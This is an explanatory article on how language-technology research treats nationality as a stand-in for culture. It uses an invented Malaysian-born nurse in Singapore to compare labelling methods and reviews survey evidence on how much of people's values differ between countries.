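# Nationality, positionality and intersecting identities in computational models of culture

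## What do culture, identity and positionality mean?

Computational models of culture are computer systems that researchers build to handle the habits, beliefs and ways of speaking of different groups of people, or test to see how well they do so. The group is very often a country. This work belongs to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with human language.

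An invented example shows where that gets difficult. A nurse posts online in English about what she eats on night shifts during Ramadan, the month when Muslims fast from dawn to sunset. She is Muslim, was born in Malaysia, speaks Tamil at home and works in Singapore. Which culture does the post belong to? A program that sorts posts by location would file it under Singapore, and one that sorts by birthplace would file it under Malaysia. One that sorts by the language of the text would have only English to go on, which fits London as well as Singapore. Her home language might suggest southern India, where she may never have been. The subject of the post, how to eat enough before dawn on a busy ward, could mean more to a fasting nurse in Birmingham than to her neighbours in Singapore. Each of these answers is reasonable, which makes it hard to choose one.

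### Models, benchmarks and proxies

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then tune to answer requests. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an agreed scoring method, which lets developers compare systems.

Developers have practical reasons to want a system that fits its users' cultures. A shopping assistant should not order food that breaks the user's religious rules, and an image generator should show the right banknotes. Fairness is also a concern, because a model that gives everybody the same answer tends to give the answer of whichever group dominates its training text. The field has grown fast for these reasons. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 375 papers and sorts the abilities that developers aim for into nine kinds, including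 knowing facts about a culture, translating without losing cultural nuance, and predicting how people of a given culture answer surveys about values. Developers can test one ability in several ways. To check whether a model knows Jewish dietary law, they can ask it which foods the law forbids, or request a kosher recipe and look for pork.

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reduces the aims to four. A system should adapt to the user's culture. It should also refrain from adapting when that is inappropriate, because adaptation can easily become stereotyping, and because people who speak a dialect may want software to understand it but not to use it. The other two aims are to cover many cultures and to cover each in some depth. Depth requires local informants and time, while covering many cultures is much easier if they are divided by country, because large surveys already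 divide their data that way.

Nationality is often used as a cultural proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for culture. Some proxies mark the boundaries of a culture (nationality, religion, ethnicity) and others represent its content (food, etiquette, values). Of 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 that Zhou and colleagues examined, 36% used nationality, and 28% acknowledged that their proxy was too coarse to capture variation within a group. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) notes that NLP researchers have defined "culture" broadly and often inconsistently, so there is no agreement on what a proxy should represent. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) takes the seemingly reasonable position that some reliance on proxies is unavoidable and that readers should treat each one as a partial view of culture. It warns that a benchmark can look cross-cultural while testing only one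 narrow aspect of culture, such as trivia.

*The Culture Within* (2026) introduces CultureLens, a benchmark built from the profiles of 75 countries in the Cultural Atlas, a reference work on social norms. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, extracted individual norms of behaviour from each profile. For each norm, it wrote a short scene that does not name the country, with clues to the country that experimenters can add or leave out, and two possible responses, one in line with the norm and one against it. The benchmark has 9,261 records, and three human annotators checked 100 each. *The Culture Within* acknowledges that norms vary within countries and between individuals, and it treats the profiles as preferences, not universal truths, but every record is still based on a country. Anyone who wanted to use the benchmark to judge a model's reply to the nurse would first have to decide whether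 she counts as Singaporean or Malaysian. That choice would become her country label, meaning the name of a country attached to a text, a person or an answer as if it named a culture.

### Identity as something people produce

NLP researchers tend to treat identity, like culture, as a value in a data column. Muti, Bassignana and Nozza (2026), in *Rethinking Identity in Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 202 papers and found that the largest share equated identity with fixed demographic categories such as gender, race, age or nationality. In smaller groups of papers, identity meant a user's behaviour over time, a way of speaking, or the character that a chatbot takes on. The review covers mostly papers with the word "identity" in the title or abstract, so it largely misses researchers who sort people by nationality without mentioning identity.

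Sociolinguists, who study language in its social setting, mostly mean something else. The account that Zhou and colleagues recommend to NLP comes from Bucholtz and Hall (2005), in *Identity and interaction*. The two linguists define identity as the social positioning of self and other, and they rest their framework on five principles:

- Emergence: identity comes out of interaction. It is the product of how people talk and act, where common sense would make it the source.
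- Positionality: identity exists on several levels at once, from broad demographic groups through local categories to the roles and attitudes that people take up in the moment.
- Indexicality: people convey identity through signs that point to social meanings by association, such as an accent, a label or a turn of phrase.
- Relationality: an identity has meaning only in relation to other identities. Likeness and difference matter here, and so does whether others accept a person as genuine, or as having any authority.
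- Partialness: every account of an identity is incomplete. Identity is partly deliberate and partly habit, and the rest depends on negotiation, on what other people perceive and on ideologies larger than anyone in the conversation.

The first principle is the hardest to reconcile with a database. On this view, writing the post and getting replies to it is part of being a Muslim, a colleague or a Malaysian abroad, so the nurse's post does not simply report an identity that was already complete. An analyst can doubt the strong form of this claim, since the nurse was born in Malaysia whether or not she ever mentions it, and still accept that her birthplace does not determine what being Malaysian involves on a given evening.

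### The three levels of positionality

The second principle bears most directly on country labels. At the broad level, the nurse fits categories like those on a census form: woman, Muslim, Tamil speaker, born in Malaysia, resident in Singapore. Nationality belongs at this level, as one category among several. These categories may also be hard to separate. Intersectionality, a term from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, is the claim that we can't understand a person's position under several categories at once by considering each one separately.

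The middle level consists of categories that people in one place have made for themselves and that an outsider learns by spending time there. For example, staff on the nurse's ward might distinguish the permanent night crew from those who rotate, and everyone on the night crew might know who pools food for the meal before dawn. No census includes a category for that group, but it may well be what the post is about.

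Identity can also shift from moment to moment. In the post, she might be complaining about the canteen or giving tips to new staff. When a younger colleague asks underneath whether it is safe to fast all day after a night on the ward, she answers as a health professional. When a cousin in Penang jokes that hospital food in Singapore tastes of nothing, she might defend it as someone who belongs in Singapore, or agree as a Malaysian who misses the food at home. So nationality, too, can be something she takes up for one reply and then drops, and a label fixed in advance will miss that even when it names the right country.

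Recorded conversations show the same shift. Hall and Bucholtz (2013), in *Epilogue*, discuss an interview in which a foreign-born linguist asked a woman from Shetland about the Scots language. The linguist began as the expert, but when the talk turned from the national language to local speech, the woman became an expert too, though neither person's demographic details had changed. She was a native speaker of a Shetland dialect, which she at first described as not being Scots.

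A single remark can carry several kinds of social meaning at once. In *Social Meaning and Linguistic Variation*, Hall-Lew, Moore and Podesva (2021) describe a schoolgirl, Meg, who heard her friend Kim and some other girls say they bought clothes at an expensive department store. Meg turned to the researcher recording them and said, "They're all posh, these, aren't they?" She takes a stance by distancing herself from her friends and inviting the researcher to agree. The structure of her sentence also suggests a persona, a recognisable type of person, because pupils at that school who engaged in anti-school practices used it more than others did, and Meg had lately been spending time with a wilder crowd. The word "posh" brings in social class. Hall-Lew and colleagues point out that someone who knew nothing about the school might hear only a working-class girl being blunt. A system with only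 broad categories is in roughly the same position as that listener.

This makes counting harder. A researcher can list the world's countries before collecting any data, but not the groups on every hospital ward, let alone the stances in every conversation. The case for positionality is that these lower levels exist and affect what people mean, but it does not include a way to measure them.

"Positionality" also has an older use. In feminist epistemology, the study of how social position shapes knowledge, it refers to the standpoint of whoever makes a claim, and many social scientists now publish statements describing their own. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, extend this use to language models, arguing that a model's output always reflects some standpoint. "Researcher positionality", "dataset positionality" and "model positionality" have this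 older sense, while "positionality" alone refers to Bucholtz and Hall's levels.

### Three waves of sociolinguistics

Linguists had an argument about social class that was similar to the one about nationality. In *Three Waves of Variation Study*, Eckert (2012) divides the history of research on why people in one community speak differently into three waves.

The first wave began with William Labov's 1966 study of New York City. Labov recorded interviews and counted features of pronunciation, such as how often people said "thing" with a "t" at the front. Higher-class speakers used the "t" less often, and individual speakers used it less in careful speech than in casual speech. Other researchers found similar patterns in Britain, Panama and Iran. They chose categories beforehand (class, sex, age, ethnicity) and then found speakers for each combination, which reduced speakers to what Eckert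 calls "bundles of demographic characteristics". The upper working and lower middle classes, who were the most involved in local life, led changes in pronunciation, although the theory implied that those at the bottom of the class ladder would. This suggested that speaking that way had some local value, which a survey could not identify.

Researchers in the second wave spent long periods in one place and worked with the categories they found there. Eckert did this in high schools in the suburbs of Detroit, where the pupils recognised two opposed camps. "Jocks" were bound for college and built their social lives around school activities. "Burnouts" mostly took vocational courses and socialised in the neighbourhood and the wider city. Jocks tended to come from better-off families, but enough pupils crossed over for Eckert to separate the effect of the camp from that of the parents' class. Three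 changes in pronunciation were spreading outward from the city at the time, and pupils' use of them followed their camp rather than their parents' class. The broad category of class had been an indirect indicator of which camp a pupil belonged to.

The local categories turned out to be rough as well. Only about half the pupils called themselves jocks or burnouts; the others said they were "in-betweens". Whether pupils went cruising in Detroit predicted urban pronunciation better than whether they were jocks or burnouts. One small circle of girls, whom other burnouts called "burned-out burnouts", used more non-standard forms than anybody else in the school, including the boys. Eckert concluded that ways of speaking point to characteristics, such as toughness or independence, and point to groups only through those characteristics. Second-wave studies had equated identity with membership of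 a category. Third-wave researchers treat identity as a performance that speakers put together from pronunciation, vocabulary, clothes and much else, and that can change what those things mean.

Zhou and colleagues liken the present criticism of nationality in NLP to the discontent that ended the first wave. In both cases researchers choose a coarse category from outside, place people in it, and interpret it using general knowledge about the category instead of knowledge of the people. The comparison is a good one, though it is more favourable to country labels than it first appears. Labov's class patterns were real and held up in city after city. Eckert grants that surveys owed their main virtues, coverage and replicability, to the categories that later researchers found inadequate. Developers who want one benchmark for 75 countries want the same two things. Current practice also falls short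 of the first wave in one respect. Labov recorded actual New Yorkers and could notice when they didn't behave as expected for their class. A benchmark that starts from a written profile of a country has no individual speakers in its data, so it can't reveal people who depart from that profile.

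## How does language technology assign a text to a national culture?

Researchers assign countries to texts and answers in six main ways. They use the language of a text, its author's location, the nationality of the people who write or judge the material, national survey results, or statements that people make online about a group, or they name a country in a prompt to a language model. These methods can produce identical labels, so "Egypt" in a data file may refer to a web address ending in ".eg", an Egyptian annotator, or a prompt containing the word "Egyptian".

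### Language and location

Language is the easiest clue to use. A program identifies the language of a text and treats it as a proxy for a culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) attributes the method's popularity to the fact that every text has a language, while details such as the local health system have to be added by somebody and are often missing. A medical question in Spanish, however, could come from a patient in Argentina, a health worker in rural Mexico or a doctor in Madrid, who have different treatments available and different beliefs about illness.

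*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark for reward models, which score another model's answers during training. CARB covers 14 national cultures and labels them with the names of ten languages. American and British cultures are labelled "English", Spanish and Mexican "Spanish", and Saudi Arabian, Iraqi and Jordanian "Arabic". Each of the other seven, such as Korean and Vietnamese, has its own language label, which is therefore effectively a country label. The method works worst for people who write in a second language, because it gives them the label of that language's best-known native speakers.

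Location can link a text to a national culture, but the available data may not show where the author is from. A geotag, the coordinates that a phone attaches to a post, records where the phone was, so a tourist's photograph of dinner counts towards the country they are visiting. The location field in a profile contains whatever the user typed, which might be a birthplace, a current city or a joke. For the web pages that models train on, researchers usually have only the web address.

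Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried to identify the countries of 30.9 billion documents from their web addresses alone. Their program first checks the address for an explicit setting such as "country=ca". If there is none, it checks a table of 1.3 million known sites and sections of sites, then hints such as the "uk" in uk.airbnb.com, and finally the address's national ending. To build the table, the team sampled earlier crawls of the web and counted each page as votes for a country. A page counted for 3 votes if its national ending agreed with two separate declarations of language and region by the site, 2 if the ending was the only clue, and 1.5 if the only clue was a hint elsewhere in the address. To get a high-confidence label, a site needed at least 20 votes for one country, a 90% share of its votes and an appearance in three crawls.

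The program found a country for 25.61% of the documents, and over a third of those labels depended only on the national ending of the web address. The team then compared samples of the labels with the country of the server and the region declared on the page. Even among high-confidence labels, only 21.9% matched the server and 41.4% matched the declared region. In 14.4% of cases all three differed. For example, an Egyptian recipe in Arabic might be hosted on a French network under a .com address. These indications aren't exactly wrong, but they don't give the cook's nationality. Al Ghussin and colleagues warn against reading their labels as an author's location, identity or culture.

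Adding a country to a language does seem to capture some differences in topic. The team compared the mix of topics on pages in the same language from different countries, using a distance that is zero when two mixes are identical. Arabic pages from Egypt and Morocco were 0.079 apart, and English pages from India and the United States were 0.071 apart. When the team split one country's pages in half at random, the halves were almost always less than 0.002 apart. The nature of the differences between countries is less clear, because the automatic topic categories matched those human annotators had agreed on in only 22.4% of cases. About a third of the language-country combinations also took more than half their pages from a single website.

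### Annotators

Annotators write a dataset's questions or judge its answers, and each question or judgement is labelled with the annotator's country, based on their nationality or residence. *CulturalBench* (2024) has 1,696 questions about 45 countries, with 17 to 59 for each. It counts Hong Kong and Taiwan separately from China, so even the list of countries involves some judgement about where one culture stops. BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, covers 16 regions and 13 languages. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, commend BLEnD for drawing on recent information from the communities concerned but criticise it for relying on national groups.

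People do not always describe themselves by country. *CulturalTeaming* (2024), the project behind an early version of CulturalBench, let participants name the culture they had in mind and then sorted their descriptions into broader categories. It put "Maori" under New Zealander and "Egyptian and muslim" under Egyptian. It sorted "Chinese-American" by ancestry, under Chinese, but "Greek American" by country of residence, under American, and nothing in the labels explains the difference.

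An annotator's nationality and the language of a text can also suggest different cultures. *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of practical tasks in many languages, relied on 15 volunteers from universities and industrial research labs. Most were native speakers of the language they covered, but Chinese nationals handled Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese. The volunteer for Japanese had studied the language for ten years and lived in a Japanese-speaking community for one. Labelling by the annotator's nationality would assign the Japanese material to Chinese culture, while labelling by language would assign it to Japanese culture, even though no Japanese person wrote it.

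A handful of annotators may not be enough, even when all of them come from the right country. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), participants agreed least when they judged scenarios set in their own country, perhaps because they knew more of the exceptions. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025) gives the example of tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north. Two annotators, one from each region, would give different answers for China, and a majority vote among ten would reflect whichever region more of them came from.

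Larger samples reduce this problem. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of nearly 200,000 comparisons between model answers. Its samples come from five countries and take account of age, gender and ethnicity. They give a much better estimate of what people in each country prefer, but few projects could afford such samples for 45 countries.

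### National surveys

In the World Values Survey, people in many countries answer the same questions about subjects such as religion, family and politics. The social psychologist Geert Hofstede used questionnaires to place countries on dimensions such as individualism and "power distance", roughly how far people accept unequal power. Researchers who use such sources summarize the answers of each national sample as a set of figures for that country. They then put the same questions to a language model and measure how close its answers are to those figures.

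GlobalOpinionQA is a widely used example. *CAReDiO* (2025) reports that it contains 2,556 items from the World Values Survey and the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) reports that the dataset keeps the full spread of each country's answers to each question. This is more informative than a single average, which can be the same for a country where everyone chooses the middle option and one where people split between the extremes.

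CAReDiO itself scores a model's alignment with a culture on a scale up to 100:

alignment = (1 − d / d_max) × 100

Here d is the distance between the model's answers and the culture's, and d_max is the largest distance possible. Suppose one question has answers from 1 to 10, the country's figure is 7 and the model's answer is 4. The distance is 3 out of a possible 9, so the alignment is 67.

Someone has to assign a post or a model's reply to a country before comparing it with survey data, because a survey cannot identify a text as Malaysian or Singaporean. Habits not covered by the survey's questions do not affect the score. *Fluent but Foreign* reports the criticism that Hofstede's dimensions and the map of cultures based on the World Values Survey treat nations as homogeneous, but still considers them useful scaffolding for early work. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*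 (2026) argues that scoring models against such surveys is the wrong way to assess cultural alignment.

Researchers may still label answers by country when a survey question is open-ended. *Cultural Authenticity* draws on a survey that asked people in nine countries which practices, artefacts or other attributes they considered most important in their culture. Respondents could answer in their own words. The analysis then grouped the answers by country, which *Cultural Authenticity* describes as the norm in the field.

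### Mined statements and persona prompts

Some developers use programs to search web posts for descriptions of how a cultural group behaves and turn them into short statements. Zhou and colleagues say these generally follow the pattern "In cultural group, belief is widely accepted." Weiyan Shi and colleagues built one such collection, CultureBank, from online communities in 2024. Each statement is labelled with the group it describes, which may not be the writer's own. If a British visitor complains online that Singaporeans reserve café tables with packets of tissues, the statement is filed under Singapore. Zhou and colleagues argue that this method can only collect stereotypes. The choice of websites adds another bias, because users of Reddit, X and Wikipedia are, as AlKhamissi and colleagues point out, mostly Western, male, urban and at ease with computers.

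A collection built from people's remarks will also contain more behavior that surprised someone than behavior everyone shares, because people rarely post about ordinary things such as colleagues saying good morning.

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a person with stated attributes, so the national label is chosen before the text is generated. For example, an experimenter types "You are a Malaysian nurse" and labels the reply Malaysian. A 2024 study led by Badr AlKhamissi compared language models' answers to 30 questions from the World Values Survey with those of human respondents. According to *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, the models' answers shifted when the prompt was in a country's dominant language or included details of a persona from that culture. *Whose Norms?* likewise found that country explained more of the variation in judgements than age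 or gender did, among both models and people.

Naming a country changes what a model writes, but does not necessarily bring the model closer to the people of that country. *Whose Norms?* found that models could pick the answer most people chose and still misjudge how divided people were. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite a study in which telling models to adopt a culture's perspective reduced Western bias for most countries, but caution that such instructions sometimes introduce new biases.

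Templates can also exaggerate the differences between cultures. CAReDiO inserts a country's name into a template that prompts a model to refine questions so that they bring out what is both representative of and distinctive to that country's culture. The prompt includes an instruction to avoid points that cultures have in common. This is a sensible way to get training examples that separate one country from another, but a model that followed the instruction closely would tend to leave out shared practices. For example, it would tend to omit the meal before dawn in Ramadan from descriptions of Malaysia, Egypt and Muslim households in Birmingham, because the meal is common to all three.

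### One post, several labels

Different methods can assign the post by the nurse in Singapore to different countries. If her phone tagged it with the hospital's location and her profile lists Penang, Malaysia, as her home town, a method that uses location tags would assign the post to Singapore, while one that uses profiles would assign it to Malaysia.

| Method | What decides the label | Label |
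|---|---|---|
| Language | She wrote in English | "English", which in CARB means American and British |
| Geotag | Her phone was at the hospital | Singapore |
| Profile | She typed "Penang" | Malaysia |
| Web address | The site ends in .com, with no other clue | None |
| Web address | The site ends in .sg | Singapore |
| Annotator's nationality | She holds a Malaysian passport | Malaysia |
| Annotator's residence | She lives in Singapore | Singapore |
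| National survey | An interviewer includes her in a sample of residents | Singapore |
| Mined statement | The group that a program picks out of her wording | Muslims, nurses or Singaporeans |
| Persona prompt | The country that an experimenter types | Either country |

The two rows for annotators apply only if a project recruits her to write or judge material. If the project instead recruits Americans to judge her post, their opinion of fasting on a night shift is recorded as an American view, even though the question is about her life. A dataset that merges several sources could easily count her as Singaporean in one place and Malaysian in another. None of the methods would record that she speaks Tamil at home.

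Grouping countries into larger units does not necessarily help. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that SeaExam, a benchmark for Southeast Asia, puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. With that label, nobody would have to choose between the nurse's two countries, but she would be assigned the same culture as people in Thailand, most of whom are Buddhist.

### How common country labels are

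The share of research that uses country labels depends on what counts as a country label. Zhou and colleagues' figure of 36% counts papers that used nationality. Chakraborty and colleagues tagged papers by language, country or another proxy, but as CARB shows, a language label may also correspond to a single country. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping language and country together. They reviewed 127 publications and found that most of the work relied on standard language or country boundaries.

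Authors often acknowledge limitations. In the sample that Zhou and colleagues examined, 40% said they had covered too few cultures, 28% said their proxy was too coarse, and 12% said their data could not reflect change over time. Adding more countries would address the first limitation but not the other two.

AlKhamissi and colleagues took a closer look at fewer benchmarks, about 20 that they picked by hand. They distinguish four ways of framing culture:

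- Knowledge: facts, traditions and symbols that a model can recall, such as foods and holidays. CulturalBench belongs here.
- Preference: moral, social or political attitudes that a group shares. NormAd, which tests how models judge everyday etiquette in 75 countries, is an example.
- Dynamics, which their abstract calls performance: meanings that people create in particular situations, through conversation, stories or the expression of emotion. CuLEmo, a benchmark on emotions across cultures, comes under this heading.
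- Bias: stereotypes and the harm they do, especially in connection with race, gender and class. BBQ, a set of questions that tests for stereotyped answers, is typical.

Most prominent benchmarks rely on the knowledge and preference framings of culture, which are the easiest to divide by country. The dynamics framing is closest to the sociolinguists' view that identity develops through interaction.

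The review also includes a table that marks benchmarks for six methodological faults. The table has 21 rows, although the text refers to 20 benchmarks. It marks six benchmarks for treating nation-states as cultures: BLEnD, CDEval, CultureAtlas (a dataset, not the Cultural Atlas behind CultureLens), LLM-GLOBE, SeaExam and X-FACTR. It marks roughly three-quarters of the rows for treating a few annotators as representatives of a whole culture.

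The six marks out of 21 in AlKhamissi and colleagues' table are a poor guide to how many benchmarks use country labels. CulturalBench sorts its questions by country and NormAd covers etiquette in 75 countries, but neither is marked. Several other benchmarks in the table, such as BBQ, deal with stereotypes and have little reason to represent countries. AlKhamissi and colleagues say they wanted conceptual clarity rather than statistical coverage, so the marks are best read as their judgement of where the problem is most serious.

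A broader review by Wu and colleagues (2025) covered 105 benchmarks. According to *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, the review found that they concentrated heavily on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* reports that 97.1% focused on majorities, which is 102 of the 105.

### Why researchers choose countries

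Researchers use countries to represent cultures largely because the data are already sorted by country. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), which adjusts a model's internal features to make its output fit a country, calls the choice of country "pragmatic given available datasets" and acknowledges that it flattens diversity within countries. The World Values Survey and Pew publish results by country. Companies that recruit participants online commonly let researchers filter them by nationality or residence, so a project can recruit 50 Kenyans within days. Finding 50 Muslim nurses who work nights would take much longer, and there would be no published survey to compare them with.

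An international standard gives each country a two-letter code, such as EG for Egypt. Al Ghussin and colleagues used these codes to match their web pages with 277 cultural benchmarks. The standard also covers provinces and states, but nothing similar exists for congregations or hospital wards, so two teams studying the same local group might well give it different names and never notice the overlap.

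Developers who want to claim that a system works worldwide can also extend its coverage by adding a row to a table for each country, but in practice coverage is uneven. Al Ghussin and colleagues found 863 combinations of language and country that no regionally focused benchmark covered, including Bosnian in Bosnia, which has 3 million web pages. Chakraborty and colleagues see scale and convenience as trading off against precision, and found that dataset builders used social-science theory less often than more convenient sources.

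Besides being convenient, country labels suit the many questions that have national answers, since states make laws, issue currency, set school curricula and run or regulate hospitals. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that the nation can be a useful category for regulatory purposes, as long as it is one layer among several. If the nurse asked a chatbot what extra pay she was owed for working nights, Singapore would be the right label wherever she was born, but it would be much less help if she asked what to cook before dawn.

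## How much of people's values does nationality explain?

The law of the country where a nurse works affects her night pay, but it doesn't settle her opinions about obedience, equality or money, and people of the same nationality often disagree about these. Researchers measure that disagreement with the between-country share, the fraction of the total variance in an answer or trait that lies between country averages rather than among people within countries. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The total is exactly the sum of the variance of country averages around the overall average and the variance of people around their own country's average.

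between-country share = between-country variance ÷ total variance

The share of variation in answers that nationality explains ranges from 0, when every country has the same average, to 1, when countries differ but everyone within a country gives the same answer. If the share is 10%, guessing each respondent's answer from their national average gives an average squared error 10% smaller than always guessing the world average.

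### What a share of 10% looks like

Suppose psychologists score people on how much they value tradition, and the scores have a variance of 100, 10 of it between countries and 90 within them. The country averages then have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, the square root of 10.

Two countries whose averages lie two of those standard deviations apart differ by 6.3 points. That is a wide gap. If country averages follow a normal curve, it could separate a country that outranks 84% of the others from one that outranks only 16%. But if one person is picked at random from each country, the difference between their scores has a variance of 90 + 90 = 180, and so a standard deviation of about 13.4 points. The gap between the countries is only 0.47 of that. If these differences also follow a normal curve, the person from the higher country has a 68% chance of scoring higher.

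In about one pair out of three, the order of the two people is the reverse of the order of their countries, compared with one pair out of two for a coin toss. The two orders match in 76% of pairs when the between-country share is 20%, and in 90% when it is about 45%.

Treating a national average as a description of individuals is called the ecological fallacy. If the two countries in the example were Malaysia and Singapore, a program that assumed the nurse was more traditional than the Singaporean at the next desk would be wrong about a third of the time, even with the correct averages. It is also an ecological fallacy to assume that a relationship between traits across countries holds within each country. Countries where people value obedience highly might have larger families on average, but within any one of those countries, parents who value obedience would not necessarily have more children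 than other parents.

Fallacies of this kind have a long history in management research, where Hofstede's country scores have been popular for decades. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) calls descriptions of consumers or organisations that start from national values "invalid and misleading". Hofstede answered such criticism by saying that his scores apply only to nations. A benchmark that compares a model's answers with a country's survey results can stay within that limit, but a chatbot that answers every user from the country according to the national average applies national data to individuals.

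### The evidence that people differ mostly within countries

Hofstede acknowledged in 1980 that country of residence accounted for 4.2% of the variance in answers to the original survey. Later researchers who reanalysed the data put the figure at 1% to 7%, depending on the question. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) cite both results in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, where they review earlier work and then make a much larger calculation of their own.

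Taras and colleagues gathered 558 studies that had used Hofstede's questionnaire or a similar one. The studies measured four values: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, "masculinity" (roughly, competition and success over care and quality of life) and discomfort with uncertainty. Differences between countries accounted for 16% to 21% of the variance, depending on the value. Occupation, though divided into only seven categories, explained more than country did for some values, including about half the variance in acceptance of unequal power. For masculinity, country explained more than occupation (18.5% against 12.8%). Age and gender explained very little. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may have more work values in common with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. But they allow that country may be the best available proxy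 for language, food and traditions, which many benchmarks in language technology test.

Their figure of 16% to 21% describes variation among samples, not individuals, because each data point is the average of a sample, such as a class of students or a group of managers. They also merged some countries into regions. All the Arab countries count as one unit, so any difference between Egypt and Morocco went into the "within-country" part. Economic freedom and corruption sorted the samples better than country did, by a statistic that allows for the number of groups. But these are odd alternatives to country, because agencies publish both indices country by country, so a sample's corruption score depends largely on its country and decade.

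Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, worked with three separate datasets, each with its own way of measuring values:

| Survey | Respondents | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 41,968 students and teachers | 67 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | 42,359 people in representative samples | 19, all European |
| World Values Survey | 84,887 people in representative samples | 62 |

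Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to autonomy, close relationships and competence. Only conformity values fit the view of culture as a system of meanings that a society shares. The researchers also checked two ways a questionnaire could hide national differences. People might rate themselves against their compatriots, so that a fairly obedient person in a very obedient country ticks "not very obedient". They might also differ in how readily they tick the ends of a scale. Neither explained the result, which Fischer and Schwartz take to refute strong claims that culture determines values.

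The third body of evidence concerns ethnic groups, which many people would expect to do better than states as containers of culture. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017), in *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, examined survey data on norms, values and attitudes from 76 countries. In the 2015 working paper of the same name, Desmet and colleagues explain the calculation. Many survey questions have answers that nobody can average, so in place of variance they used the probability that two people picked at random give different answers:

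between-group share = (disagreement in the whole population − average disagreement within groups) ÷ disagreement in the whole population

If 60% of one group and 40% of another group of equal size answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the combined population splits evenly, so two random people disagree 50% of the time. Two people from the same group disagree 48% of the time. Group membership therefore explains 0.02 ÷ 0.50, or 4%, of the variation in answers.

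Desmet and colleagues found that ethnic groups within a country accounted for 1.2% of the disagreement on average, while countries accounted for 7.4% of the disagreement worldwide. So over 90% of the world's disagreement is between people of the same country, but the share explained by country is still about six times the share explained by ethnicity within countries. Even in India, where ethnicity and values overlap most, the ethnic share was below 7.4%. The index can understate differences when a question has many possible answers, but a second measure without that flaw gave a similar ratio (0.162 for countries and 0.029 for ethnic groups).

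Even a small share can reflect a substantial difference between countries. If two equally large countries produced a share of 7.4% on a yes-or-no question, about 64% would say yes in one and 36% in the other, enough for them to vote differently in a referendum. Ethnic shares are even smaller but still have consequences. In *Breakdowns of social consensus* (2016), an article about the same research, Desmet and colleagues report that a rise of one standard deviation in the overlap between ethnicity and values was associated with a 17% increase in the probability of civil conflict.

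### The case for nations

Defenders of national culture accept most of these numbers but dispute what they measure. In *On "Nationology"*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue that culture is collective by definition, so differences between individuals are not evidence against it. A language exists even though no two speakers have the same vocabulary, and one could say the same of a national culture.

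They also argue that random survey error lowers the between-country share of variation. People misread questions, get bored halfway through, or choose 7 on a day when they might as easily have chosen 6. These errors make compatriots look different from one another, so they count as variation within countries. Researchers can correct for this when they know how reliable a questionnaire is, but Taras and colleagues could not, because most of their 558 studies lacked the necessary figures.

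Age, sex, education and income explain little of the variation in people's survey answers within countries. Desmet and colleagues found that together they accounted for 2.7% of the variance on average, and that adding ethnicity raised this to 4.1%. Some of the remaining variation must be individual, but it is hard to believe that all of it is.

Akaliyski and colleagues average people by town or region, so that random errors cancel out, and then measure how much of the variation among those averages lies between nations. According to a summary on the World Values Survey website, most of it does. Groups within five large countries also cluster by nation, and ethnic, linguistic, religious or socio-demographic categories add a negligible amount to what nations explain.

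Minkov and Hofstede (2012) had already reached a similar result in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, where regions of the same country clustered together by their values. Sub-Saharan Africa is a hard test for this claim because colonial powers drew many of its borders with little regard for who lived there. Minkov and Hofstede used World Values Survey data from the administrative regions of seven countries there and argued that national culture was meaningful there too. Bert van Pinxteren later re-examined the African data. He grants that decades of nation-building must have had an effect, but asks whether the older ethnic and linguistic distinctions matter more.

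In the worked example, where tradition scores have 10 points of variance between countries and 90 within them, nations can account for a tenth of the variation or for most of it, depending on what one compares.

| What researchers compare | Between-country variance | Other variance | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scores | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Individual scores without random error, if error makes up half of the 90 | 10 | 45 | 18% |
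| Averages of 100 people per region, if a country's regions do not differ | 10 | 0.9 | 92% |
| Averages of 100 people per region, if differences between regions make up 10 of the 90 | 10 | 10.8 | 48% |

Averaging the answers of 100 people divides the variance from their individual differences by 100, whatever caused those differences. The share of variance that nationality explains would rise from 10% to 92% whether compatriots differed only through careless mistakes or only through deeply held convictions. The high figures for regions are therefore little help in judging how much of the variation within countries is noise. Researchers would learn more by asking the same people the same questions twice.

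The last row shows that the result isn't automatic, though. If a country's regions differed from one another as much as countries do, nations would account for less than half of the variation among regional averages. Minkov, Hofstede and Akaliyski's group therefore did find that the differences between a country's regions are small compared with the differences between countries.

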